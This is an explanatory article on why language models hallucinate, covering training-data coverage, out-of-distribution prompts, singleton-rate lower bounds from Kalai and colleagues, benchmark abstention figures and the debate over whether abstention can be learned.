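# Training-data coverage and out-of-distribution inputs as causes of hallucination in language models

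## What hallucination, training coverage and out-of-distribution input mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers fit it to a training corpus, a finite body of text drawn largely from the web, books and computer code. People use the model to answer questions, summarise documents and write software, but some of its answers are false. Researchers call a false answer a hallucination when it is fluent and reads like a statement of fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that this differs fundamentally from human perceptual hallucination.

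A common explanation is that models hallucinate when a question falls outside their training data. This is partly right, but "outside their training data" covers several different situations. Telling them apart requires some idea of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks or runs of digits. The cuts need not follow letters or meaning. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the model receives the word DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K. The model holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. Training sets these numbers, and tokens with similar uses end up with similar vectors.

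The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. The vector at the final position starts out describing a single token. By the last layer, it contains the information the network has extracted from the whole prompt for predicting the next token.

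From that vector the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every exponential is positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and receives the prompt "Her birthday is in". The table gives invented scores for a woman whose birthday the corpus often mentions and for one whose birthday it never mentions.

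| Next token | Score (date often mentioned) | Probability | Score (date absent) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 0.962 | 2 | 0.319 |
| June | 2 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.319 |
| October | 2 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.319 |
| unknown | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Total | | 1.000 | | 1.000 |

For the second woman, nothing favours one month over another. The probabilities still have to add up to one, and the three months together get about 96%, because a month usually follows those words. If one of the three is right, a random draw gives a wrong month about 64% of the time. Subtracting ten from all four scores would leave the probabilities the same, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Some continuation is therefore always available, and the model can express "no information" only through tokens that mean it, such as "unknown", which are scored against the months in the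 same way as any other token. The flat distribution across the months does reflect the lack of information, but a user normally sees only the month that was drawn.

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens already chosen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write this as $p(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$. For example, once "March" is in the text, the model then predicts a day in March.

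### Base models and post-training

Next-token training needs no human labels, because the right answer at each position is the next token in the corpus. The model predicts a distribution over possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct one. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token is March, the penalty is about 0.04 for the confident prediction in the table and about 1.14 for the flat one. The network produced by this stage is the base model.

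The penalty measures how closely the model's predictions match the text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model should learn to spell correctly from an error-free corpus, but that even then it may invent a date to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" if the corpus lacks that birthday. The same group derives a mathematical lower bound on such errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

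Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example dialogues and use reinforcement learning to make outputs that score well with raters or automatic checks more likely. This stage can change how often the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or gives a response such as "I don't know."

The number of hallucinations a model produces depends heavily on how often it abstains. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its wrong answers rose to 76.7% and its correct ones to only 21.8%, although the network and its training corpus were the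 same. A guess made on request is perhaps not quite a hallucination, since it isn't presented as fact. Still, the comparison shows that gaps in the training text can explain why a model has no good answer, but not why it answers anyway.

The same numbers give different hallucination rates depending on the denominator. As a share of all questions, o4-mini's errors outnumber GPT-5-mini's by 3.7 to one. As a share of the questions each model attempted, the rates are 79% and 57%, a much smaller gap. Both denominators are valid, but a hallucination rate means little unless the denominator is stated.

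### False about the world, or unfaithful to a text

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short explainer accompanying the 2025 paper, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Other definitions are wider. For example, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also counts fluent content that external evidence doesn't support.

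*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. The word came to mean factual error in general only as models began to answer general questions. Recent surveys, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), keep both senses, calling factual errors factuality hallucination and departures from the source faithfulness hallucination.

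Two examples from Liu and colleagues show the contrast. In the first, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami, which is false about the world because Jon Fosse won. In the second, a model summarizes a news article reporting that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, and the summary says revenue exceeded them. The summary contradicts the article in the prompt, so a reader can find the error using the article alone.

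The two standards can conflict. Suppose a passage in the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, but a researcher on open-domain questions would not. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify what counts as true, how much of it is available to the model, and which source takes precedence when sources contradict each other. A workable definition of hallucination that allows for both standards is fluent output, presented as fact, that is false or that the given input does not support.

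*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, instead defines a factual hallucination as a statement that no training example entails or supports, even if the statement is true. Using this definition to study causes would be a serious mistake, because it makes the claim that gaps in the training data cause hallucinations true by definition, and no experiment could disprove it. Researchers can test that claim only if they judge falsehood against the world or the supplied text, and separately measure what the corpus contained.

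### Coverage and distribution

Coverage is how often, and in how many forms, the information that answers a prompt appears in the training text. Country capitals have high coverage, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. The birthday of a private person may appear in only one obituary. A fact repeated in a thousand copies of one sentence appears often but in only one form, without the variety that a hundred articles by different writers would provide.

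Coverage describes how well the training data supplies the answer to a question, while distribution concerns the input itself. A training corpus contains a lot of some kinds of text and very little of others, and an out-of-distribution input is one that differs in kind from what the model was trained on. The label is useful only if we say how the input differs, because a question can be unusual in topic, language, length, spelling or format and ordinary in every other way. For example, a prompt about a famous person in scrambled spelling is out of distribution but asks for a well-covered fact. A plain English question about an obscure clerk's birthday has a familiar form, but the training data probably doesn't contain the answer.

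It follows that "beyond the training data" can mean at least three things.

Sometimes the fact is missing from the training data or rare in it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, which means a model can't infer it from patterns in the rest of its training data.

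In other cases, the wording or the particular instance is new, but a rule the model has learned determines the answer. For example, a model asked for the plural of the invented noun "blicket" can apply the ordinary English rule and answer "blickets", even if the corpus doesn't contain that word. Correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the corpus is called generalisation, and a language model would be of little use without it.

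Finally, the input may contain too little information to determine an answer. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues quotes an item from a test of social bias in which two people of different religions ran from the scene of an explosion. The question is which of them likely planted the bomb. The item doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct option is "I don't know". A string of random characters is a more extreme example of such an input.

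Adding text to the corpus could supply the missing birthday. The model doesn't strictly need more text to form the plural, though more examples may help it learn the rule more firmly. More text cannot identify the bomber, because the question lacks the necessary information.

Real prompts don't always fit a single category. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three confident but wrong expansions, one of them an investment fund. The abbreviation is rare, so thin training coverage is part of the cause. It is also ambiguous without context, so asking for more would have been a good reply whatever was in the training data.

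### The long sum and the pound of feathers

If a language model is asked to add two random twelve-digit numbers, that exact question is almost certainly absent from its training data. There are about $8 \times 10^{23}$ ordered pairs of such numbers, so a corpus of a hundred trillion tokens would cover only about one pair in eight billion, even if every token were a separate worked sum. The model may still answer correctly, because column addition needs only the sums of single digits, with and without a carry, and a procedure for applying them from right to left.

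Whether a model has learned the rule, and how generally, has to be tested. MIT News reported in July 2024 on experiments in which models did well on familiar versions of tasks such as addition but badly on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that part of their skill was tied to the usual form of the problem. Those models are long out of date, but a model that seems to have learned addition in general may still have learned it only in the formats common in its training data.

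Length is a separate source of error that is easily mistaken for novelty. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated counting, logic and planning problems that they could make longer without making any single step harder. Accuracy mostly fell as the problems grew. OpenAI's o1, for example, counted words in short paragraphs almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words. They attribute part of the decline to errors accumulating across steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a twenty-step answer will be correct 82% of the time and a fifty-step answer 61% of the time, even if the steps are equally familiar.

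A wrong count can also come from how the model represents the input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues accept that the question's unfamiliarity may have contributed. But they assume the two models had similar training data, so they put more weight on DeepSeek-V3's poor fit to the task. One obstacle is that tokens hide individual letters.

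The other hard case, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", looks much easier. As worded, the two weigh the same. Kalai and colleagues use the question as an example of a prompt that may be rare in the training data and may therefore cause some models to make errors. They don't say how often it appears, and the example is odd because the question is a stock riddle, or at most a stock riddle with lead in place of bricks. A similar question has a different answer. A pound of feathers does outweigh a pound of gold, because gold is traditionally measured in troy pounds, which are lighter. If a model gets the lead question wrong, the large amount of similar text in the training data is surely a more likely cause than the question's rarity.

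Old transcripts fit that suspicion. According to *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. It also picked metal over rock and lead over metal, at a kilogram each, as if the question had been about density. These are only a few answers from one early model. In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle (2024) asked for the heaviest of four things: three pounds of air, two pounds of bricks, and one pound each of feathers and water. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bricks. By September 2024, *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-mini had answered the same question correctly, choosing the air.

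Malek and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. They minimally edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the task is to decide whether all can end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is plainly yes, since each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution.

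For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers then wrote another version with the same easy logic in a different setting (the chameleons became football fans who switch teams). Every model they tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the edited ones, even though the reworded puzzles were further from anything on the web. The edited puzzle's resemblance to a familiar text produces the wrong answer, although a model that answers the original could be charitably treating the changed number as a misprint.

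In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to well-known physical constants and units. They found that models kept returning to the memorised values, and that larger models did worse. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than earlier models, but their performance still fluctuated strongly when a simple problem was changed without altering its structure or difficulty.

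Novelty alone does not explain an error. A model can solve a new sum correctly, answer a familiar riddle incorrectly, or get a well-covered fact wrong because recall inside the network fails. Attributing a particular false answer to a gap in the training data requires showing that the corpus lacked the information needed to settle the question, and that a seemingly unfamiliar prompt was not just long or nearly identical to something the model had seen too often.

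## Theory: why facts seen only once set a floor on errors

A model cannot learn a birthday that its training corpus never mentions. Predicting error rates from this fact requires knowing how much the corpus leaves out, which cannot be counted directly. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates this amount from the number of items that appear exactly once.

### Estimating what a corpus has missed

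Suppose a corpus contains ten mentions of people's birthdays. Four are of one person, three are of a second person, and the last three are of three other people, mentioned once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next mention will be of someone new is the number of people mentioned exactly once divided by the number of mentions, or 3/10.

This works because, if the mentions are independent draws from one source, each of the ten was equally likely to come last. The last mention brings in a new person only if it is one of the three single mentions, so 3/10 is a fair estimate of how often a tenth mention does so. For an eleventh mention, there are ten earlier mentions instead of nine, which changes the estimate little.

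The algebra is short. A person who accounts for a share $p$ of all mentions in the source is absent from a sample of $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Adding up over everyone gives the expected missing mass, which is the probability that the next mention is of someone the sample lacks:

$$M_n = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

The same person appears exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing the expected number of single mentions by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which equals $M_{n-1}$ and exceeds $M_n$ by at most $1/n$. This estimate doesn't require knowing who the missing people are or how many of them exist.

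Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 99% probability, the estimate from $n$ mentions lies within $3\sqrt{\ln(400)/n}$ of the true missing mass. This margin is 0.7 percentage points for a million mentions but more than 200 for ten.

The singleton rate is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. In the toy corpus, three of the five people (60%) are singletons, but the singleton rate is 30% because it is a share of examples rather than people.

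### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a lower bound on how often a language model makes false statements. They assumed conditions very favourable to the model. The training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and none contains an error. There are no prompts, so the model only generates documents.

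Their main example is a sentence reporting that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday because of its good reviews. No rule determines whether it is true. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, since people do write such sentences. A program that writes whole sentences of this kind by itself will nearly always write false ones. The same probability distribution can be used for both prediction and generation, and training rewards it for prediction.

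Calibration links the two. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements instead of tokens. Among the statements that a model generates with probability of about $z$, the average frequency in real text should be about $z$. They use statements because one fact can be worded in many ways, and because calibrated token probabilities guarantee very little. Trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated at the token level but mostly produced gibberish.

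The argument then runs as follows. Say the missing mass is 30%, so that 30% of the facts in fresh text are absent from the training corpus. A calibrated model has to put roughly 30% of its probability on statements it has not seen. It has no means of telling which of the unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 30% therefore goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability over the training sets,

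$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; MF - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here the hallucination rate is the share of the model's generated documents that contain a false statement. $MF$ is the singleton rate (also called the monofact estimate), Mis is the degree of miscalibration, $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements of the relevant kind, and $n$ is the number of training documents.

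The ratio $|F|/|H|$ is tiny for lunches but much larger for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. The third term is then 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the formula gives no floor unless the singleton rate is higher than that. The later theorem fixes this problem.

The bound also depends on how evenly the unseen facts are spread. The version above assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version without the frequency assumption, but its error term grows with the corpus. According to *Innovation* (2026), which develops these bounds further, such a bound becomes vacuous once the corpus has more documents than there are unseen statements for each true one. *Innovation* also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from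 the much stronger conclusion that its hallucination rate is close to the missing mass.

The floor cannot be raised much above the singleton rate in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at or below it. The model memorises the corpus, then outputs a random unseen statement with probability $MF$ and otherwise repeats a seen one. It would be useless as a language model, but a general lower bound must hold for every calibrated model, including this one.

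The theory thus predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. But there is no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, because a rule determines the answer. Some facts appear only once even in a corpus that covers most of the web, because developers remove duplicates and sources such as minutes of public meetings are full of facts that nobody repeats. In many heavily skewed distributions, the share of items that appear only once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

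### Generating statements is harder than judging them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts and the option to abstain to the analysis, since real models have both, and it reaches the singleton rate by a more general argument. It compares generating text with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid.

The test for this second task is an even mixture. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training distribution $p$. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from the set $E$ of plausible false statements. Any language model can take the test. The examiner looks up the probability $\hat p(x)$ that the model assigns to a statement $x$, marks it "valid" if that exceeds $1/|E|$, and marks it "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items this procedure gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"),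 let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and let $V$ be the set of valid statements. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between two numbers: the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold $1/|E|$, and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. The first kind is a false statement that the model rates above the threshold. It appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its error rate on the test.

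The second case covers true statements that the model rates below the threshold. Calibration means that the total probability of all statements below the threshold is about the same under the model as in real text. Each true statement in this group has probability at most $1/|E|$ under the model, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold goes to false statements. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

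The bound can be very tight, as the example of a single unknown birthday shows. One date is valid and 364 are false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure marks every date as an error. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

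The reduction also covers errors that are not caused by missing text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both prompts. If the prompts are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, and adding more copies of both sentences to the corpus would not help. A model may therefore fail the validity test because it cannot represent the relevant distinction, as well as because of low coverage.

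### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The inequality gives a useful floor on errors only if $\delta$ is small, because a model can avoid all errors by letting $\delta$ grow. For example, a model makes no errors if it always replies "I don't know" or only recites true training documents word for word. The reciting model puts no probability on facts outside its corpus, but real text still contains them, so its $\delta$ is about equal to the missing mass. Subtracting that from the singleton rate leaves a floor of about zero.

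Next-token training pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Added up over a document, the training penalty is $-\log \hat p(x)$. Call the set of statements above the threshold $T$, multiply the model's probabilities for everything in $T$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the total is one again. The average penalty on real text becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} - p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr)$$

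The penalty's slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, changing $s$ slightly in one direction lowers the penalty, so training has not reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$.

This is a weak form of calibration, since it involves only one threshold. Even a model that assigned equal probability to every string would satisfy it perfectly. The theorem is stronger because it assumes so little about the model. An auditor could also measure $\delta$ fairly easily by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of the model's output. The calibration in the 2024 paper is much harder to measure, since it requires adding up the probabilities of every way of stating a fact.

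The argument has a gap because its formula uses the average penalty over fresh text from the source, while training minimises the penalty on a fixed corpus. A model that goes through the same documents many times can lower that penalty by memorising them, and its probabilities may then fit new text badly. The argument is safest for models that see most of their text only once or a few times.

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was clearly worse. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind their theorem uses. The charts still support the general picture that pretraining produces calibration and post-training can reduce it.

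### The arbitrary-facts theorem

The main result for missing facts applies this inequality to questions whose answers follow no pattern. It has rather a lot of symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | For birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | A prompt | A question about one person's birthday |
| $\mu(c)$ | How often the prompt occurs, in training and in use | High for Einstein, low for a clerk |
| $R_c$ | The possible answers, apart from abstention | 365 dates |
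| $a_c$ | The correct answer, a uniformly random choice from $R_c$, independent of all the others | The true date |
| $\alpha_c$ | Probability that the training text answers instead of abstaining | Share of texts that give the date |
| $E_c$ | The wrong answers | 364 dates |
| $N$ | Number of training examples, each a prompt with a response | Birthday examples in the corpus |
| sr | Singleton rate: prompts answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$ | People whose date appears once, per example |
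| $\delta$ | Miscalibration | As above |
| err | Share of responses that are wrong, with prompts drawn from $\mu$ | Share of birthday responses that are wrong |

Abstaining always counts as valid, so each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The theorem states that any training algorithm whatever produces a model which, with at least 99% probability, satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

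It also states that some efficient algorithm produces a perfectly calibrated model which, again with at least 99% probability, satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Kalai and colleagues prove this in their supplement by using the fact that the trained model can't depend on the correct date for a person the corpus never mentions. The date can therefore be treated as if it were picked at random after training, so the model's expected error on the validity test for that person is exactly one half. Summing over unseen people gives a test error of at least half the missing mass, up to random fluctuation. Doubling it, as the reduction requires, gives the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate by Good–Turing. The 2 in the second term's numerator is the number of valid responses per prompt. The third term combines the statistical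 slack from all these steps. In the proof it is $6\ln(300N)/\sqrt N$, and since $6\ln 300$ is 34.2, Kalai and colleagues round that constant up to 35.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points, and the rest depends on $N$.

| Training examples $N$ | Slack term | Guaranteed minimum error | Maximum for the matching algorithm |
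|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (the formula gives −71%) | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Under these assumptions the bound is uninformative below roughly 330,000 examples, because the proof has to hold for every possible distribution of prompts. Models trained on small corpora don't necessarily make fewer errors, and a calibrated model that guesses the unseen dates would still get nearly all of them wrong. $N$ counts only examples of the kind in question, so it may be much smaller for birthdays, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Miscalibration is subtracted from the bound, so with $\delta$ at 5 percentage points, the 18.0% in the third row falls to 13.0%.

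Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is looser than the theorem in two ways. First, the theorem's 20% is a share of training examples, but "20% of birthday facts" sounds like a share of people. In the toy corpus of ten mentions, these shares are 30% and 60%. Second, the guaranteed floor is slightly below 20%. It approaches 19.5% as $N$ grows, while the matching algorithm approaches 19.9%.

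Adding many "I don't know" examples to the corpus lowers $\alpha_c$ but doesn't eliminate hallucination in this theoretical model, because a calibrated language model learns how often people abstain but not when it should abstain itself. If 60% of the texts that raise a stranger's birthday give a date, the matching algorithm gives a date for an unseen stranger 60% of the time, and picks it at random. Extra abstentions lower the error rate only by making answers rarer overall.

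The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in May 2026, renumbers the theorems but keeps the same bounds, including the constants. It omits the 2025 version's passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" and its list of further causes of error. It adds that later experiments largely confirm the predicted relationship. These experiments are simulations by Miao and Kearns. According to the summary in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), changing how much of the training set is novel changes the hallucination rate as the theory predicts.

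### How far the premises hold

Some of the theorem's assumptions make the model's task easier than it really is, so dropping them should only raise the error rate. One assumption is that the training data has no errors, but real corpora contain falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues treat this as obvious and don't analyze it formally, which seems fair. They also assume that each fact has a single form. If a fact can appear in many forms, a model may fail to connect them, so they expect more errors.

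The independence assumption, by contrast, could make the floor too high. The theorem assumes that nothing else in the corpus bears on a missing answer, but real facts are often related. If a text gives someone's star sign, about 30 birthdays remain possible instead of 365. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. A model can learn the habit and will then invent fewer lunches. They concede that the messiness of real text might lower the minimum hallucination rate. For birthdays the effect is probably small, because a guess among 30 dates is still wrong about 97% of the time. Clues matter only when they leave very few likely answers. The theorem could overstate the floor considerably for someone's native language or profession, which a name or home town can make much easier to guess.

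The training examples must also be independent of one another, which makes the singleton rate hard to measure in a real corpus. If forty newspapers print the same obituary, the date in it appears forty times and is not a singleton. Such copying lowers the singleton rate without making the corpus any more likely to already contain the next person to die, so a raw count would underestimate what is missing. Removing duplicates helps, but it also removes real repetition, such as the many independent mentions of Einstein's birthday.

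For this subject, the theorem's most important assumption is that users' prompts come from the same distribution $\mu$ as the training examples. A question about an unseen clerk is rare under $\mu$ but still belongs to that distribution, so the theorem covers missing and rare facts but not out-of-distribution prompts. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among their additional factors and remark that errors often stem from prompts that differ substantially from the training distribution, but they prove no bound for it. Their only example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Kalai and Vempala give a better one, a prompt that starts to list the names of the fifteen elves of San Salami. The completion can be true only if the model breaks off and admits that it has no idea.

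When prompts come from a different distribution than the training text, the error rate can rise or fall, depending on how the distribution differs. Both papers suggest that it should be even higher, which is plausible for prompts like the one about the elves but not true in general. Suppose that 20% of the birthday mentions in fresh text are of people the corpus lacks, but only 2% of users' questions concern such people, because users mostly ask about celebrities. A model that guesses whenever it lacks the date would then be wrong about 2% of the time instead of 20%. If users mostly asked about themselves and their neighbours, the rate could be far above 20%.

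The theorem also doesn't cover questions with no definite answer. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it doesn't account for what the user meant.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a floor, and actual error rates can be much higher. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a typical reference to a book or article appears on a personal page, in a CV and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. This puts the floor for references close to zero, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues correctly say that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, and suggest that a neural network stores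 titles less reliably than a database does. But singleton rates can't be the whole explanation, even for arbitrary facts, because models also make errors on facts that the corpus repeats.

### Does the theorem make hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination can't be avoided, although many writers have argued for it and the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* seems to claim it. Their 2025 paper describes a trivial counterexample, a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer what it can, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because its $\delta$ is large.

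"Miscalibrated" here means only that the model's output doesn't have the same statistics as its training corpus. People who write about a stranger's birthday usually state the date, so a model that usually declines to give it is miscalibrated in this sense, though it can still be an excellent judge of its own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues mean calibration in this sense when they write that aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated.

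The database shows that avoiding hallucination is possible, but not that a useful model can do it. For arbitrary facts, however, abstaining loses very few correct answers. Suppose a fifth of 1,825 birthday questions (365) concern people who don't appear in the corpus. A model that abstained on those 365 instead of guessing would lose about one correct answer and avoid about 364 wrong ones, but it would have to recognise which questions they are, which is difficult.

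Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, tracks which words go together and has no representation of facts. Where the training text is thin, it has only a weak signal for the next token, and nothing inside it distinguishes weak statistical support from missing information. It must still produce some continuation, so it produces a coherent one. They also argue that rewarding abstention changes the style of the output without removing the cause, because "I don't know" is one more string of words that the model has learned to produce in certain contexts.

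Their evidence comes from a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks each answer from a language model against a structured database and blocks any it can't verify. On two sets of questions, one about American rivers and one about philosophers, it let no false answers through. They report that without the oracle, the same model still gave false answers even after prompting or fine-tuning had given it the option to abstain.

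Kalai and colleagues also hold that base models invent facts where the corpus is thin, and their proof applies to any architecture, including transformers. The disagreement is about post-training. The strong claim that a transformer can't abstain without outside help is false as stated, because a model can abstain by printing "I don't know" in the right places. Ackermann and Emanuilov partly concede this when they describe abstention as a learned pattern. How well training can teach a model where to abstain is an empirical question. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA show that a model can decline on a large scale, though still far from reliably.

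The oracle experiment shows that an external check is sufficient to prevent false statements, but not that one is necessary. A filter that passes only statements found in a correct database will pass no false ones, whatever produces them. The failed fine-tuning is more relevant to whether a check is necessary, but it involved only particular models and training runs, and the paper's claim is about every transformer.

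The GPT-4 charts are also evidence against the claim that token probabilities reflect only the density of text, and not knowledge. If the base model's probabilities on exam questions match how often it is right, they contain usable information about where it is likely to be wrong. But those were multiple-choice questions with four options. In free text, a flat distribution may mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that the answer can be phrased in many good ways, and next-token probabilities alone don't distinguish the two. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger if it is about guarantees. Training does not ensure that a language model will abstain on every question it can't answer, so an application that can tolerate no false statements needs an external check.

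## Theory: what a model risks when it generalises from finite text

The singleton bound covers facts that follow no pattern. Much of what people write does follow patterns, and a model that has learned one can produce correct statements that are not in its training data. It can also learn the wrong pattern, because more than one pattern always fits a finite set of examples.

Suppose a sample contains the numbers 4, 8 and 16, and a program has to produce another number from the same source. The rule behind the source might be the even numbers, the multiples of four, or the powers of two from 4 upwards. The number 32 is valid under all three rules, 12 is valid under two of them, and 6 is valid only if the rule is the even numbers. A program that outputs only powers of two from 4 upwards is never wrong under any of these rules, but if the rule is the even numbers, it misses 492 of the 500 valid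 numbers up to 1,000. A program that outputs any even number misses nothing, but most of its output is wrong if the rule is the powers of two.

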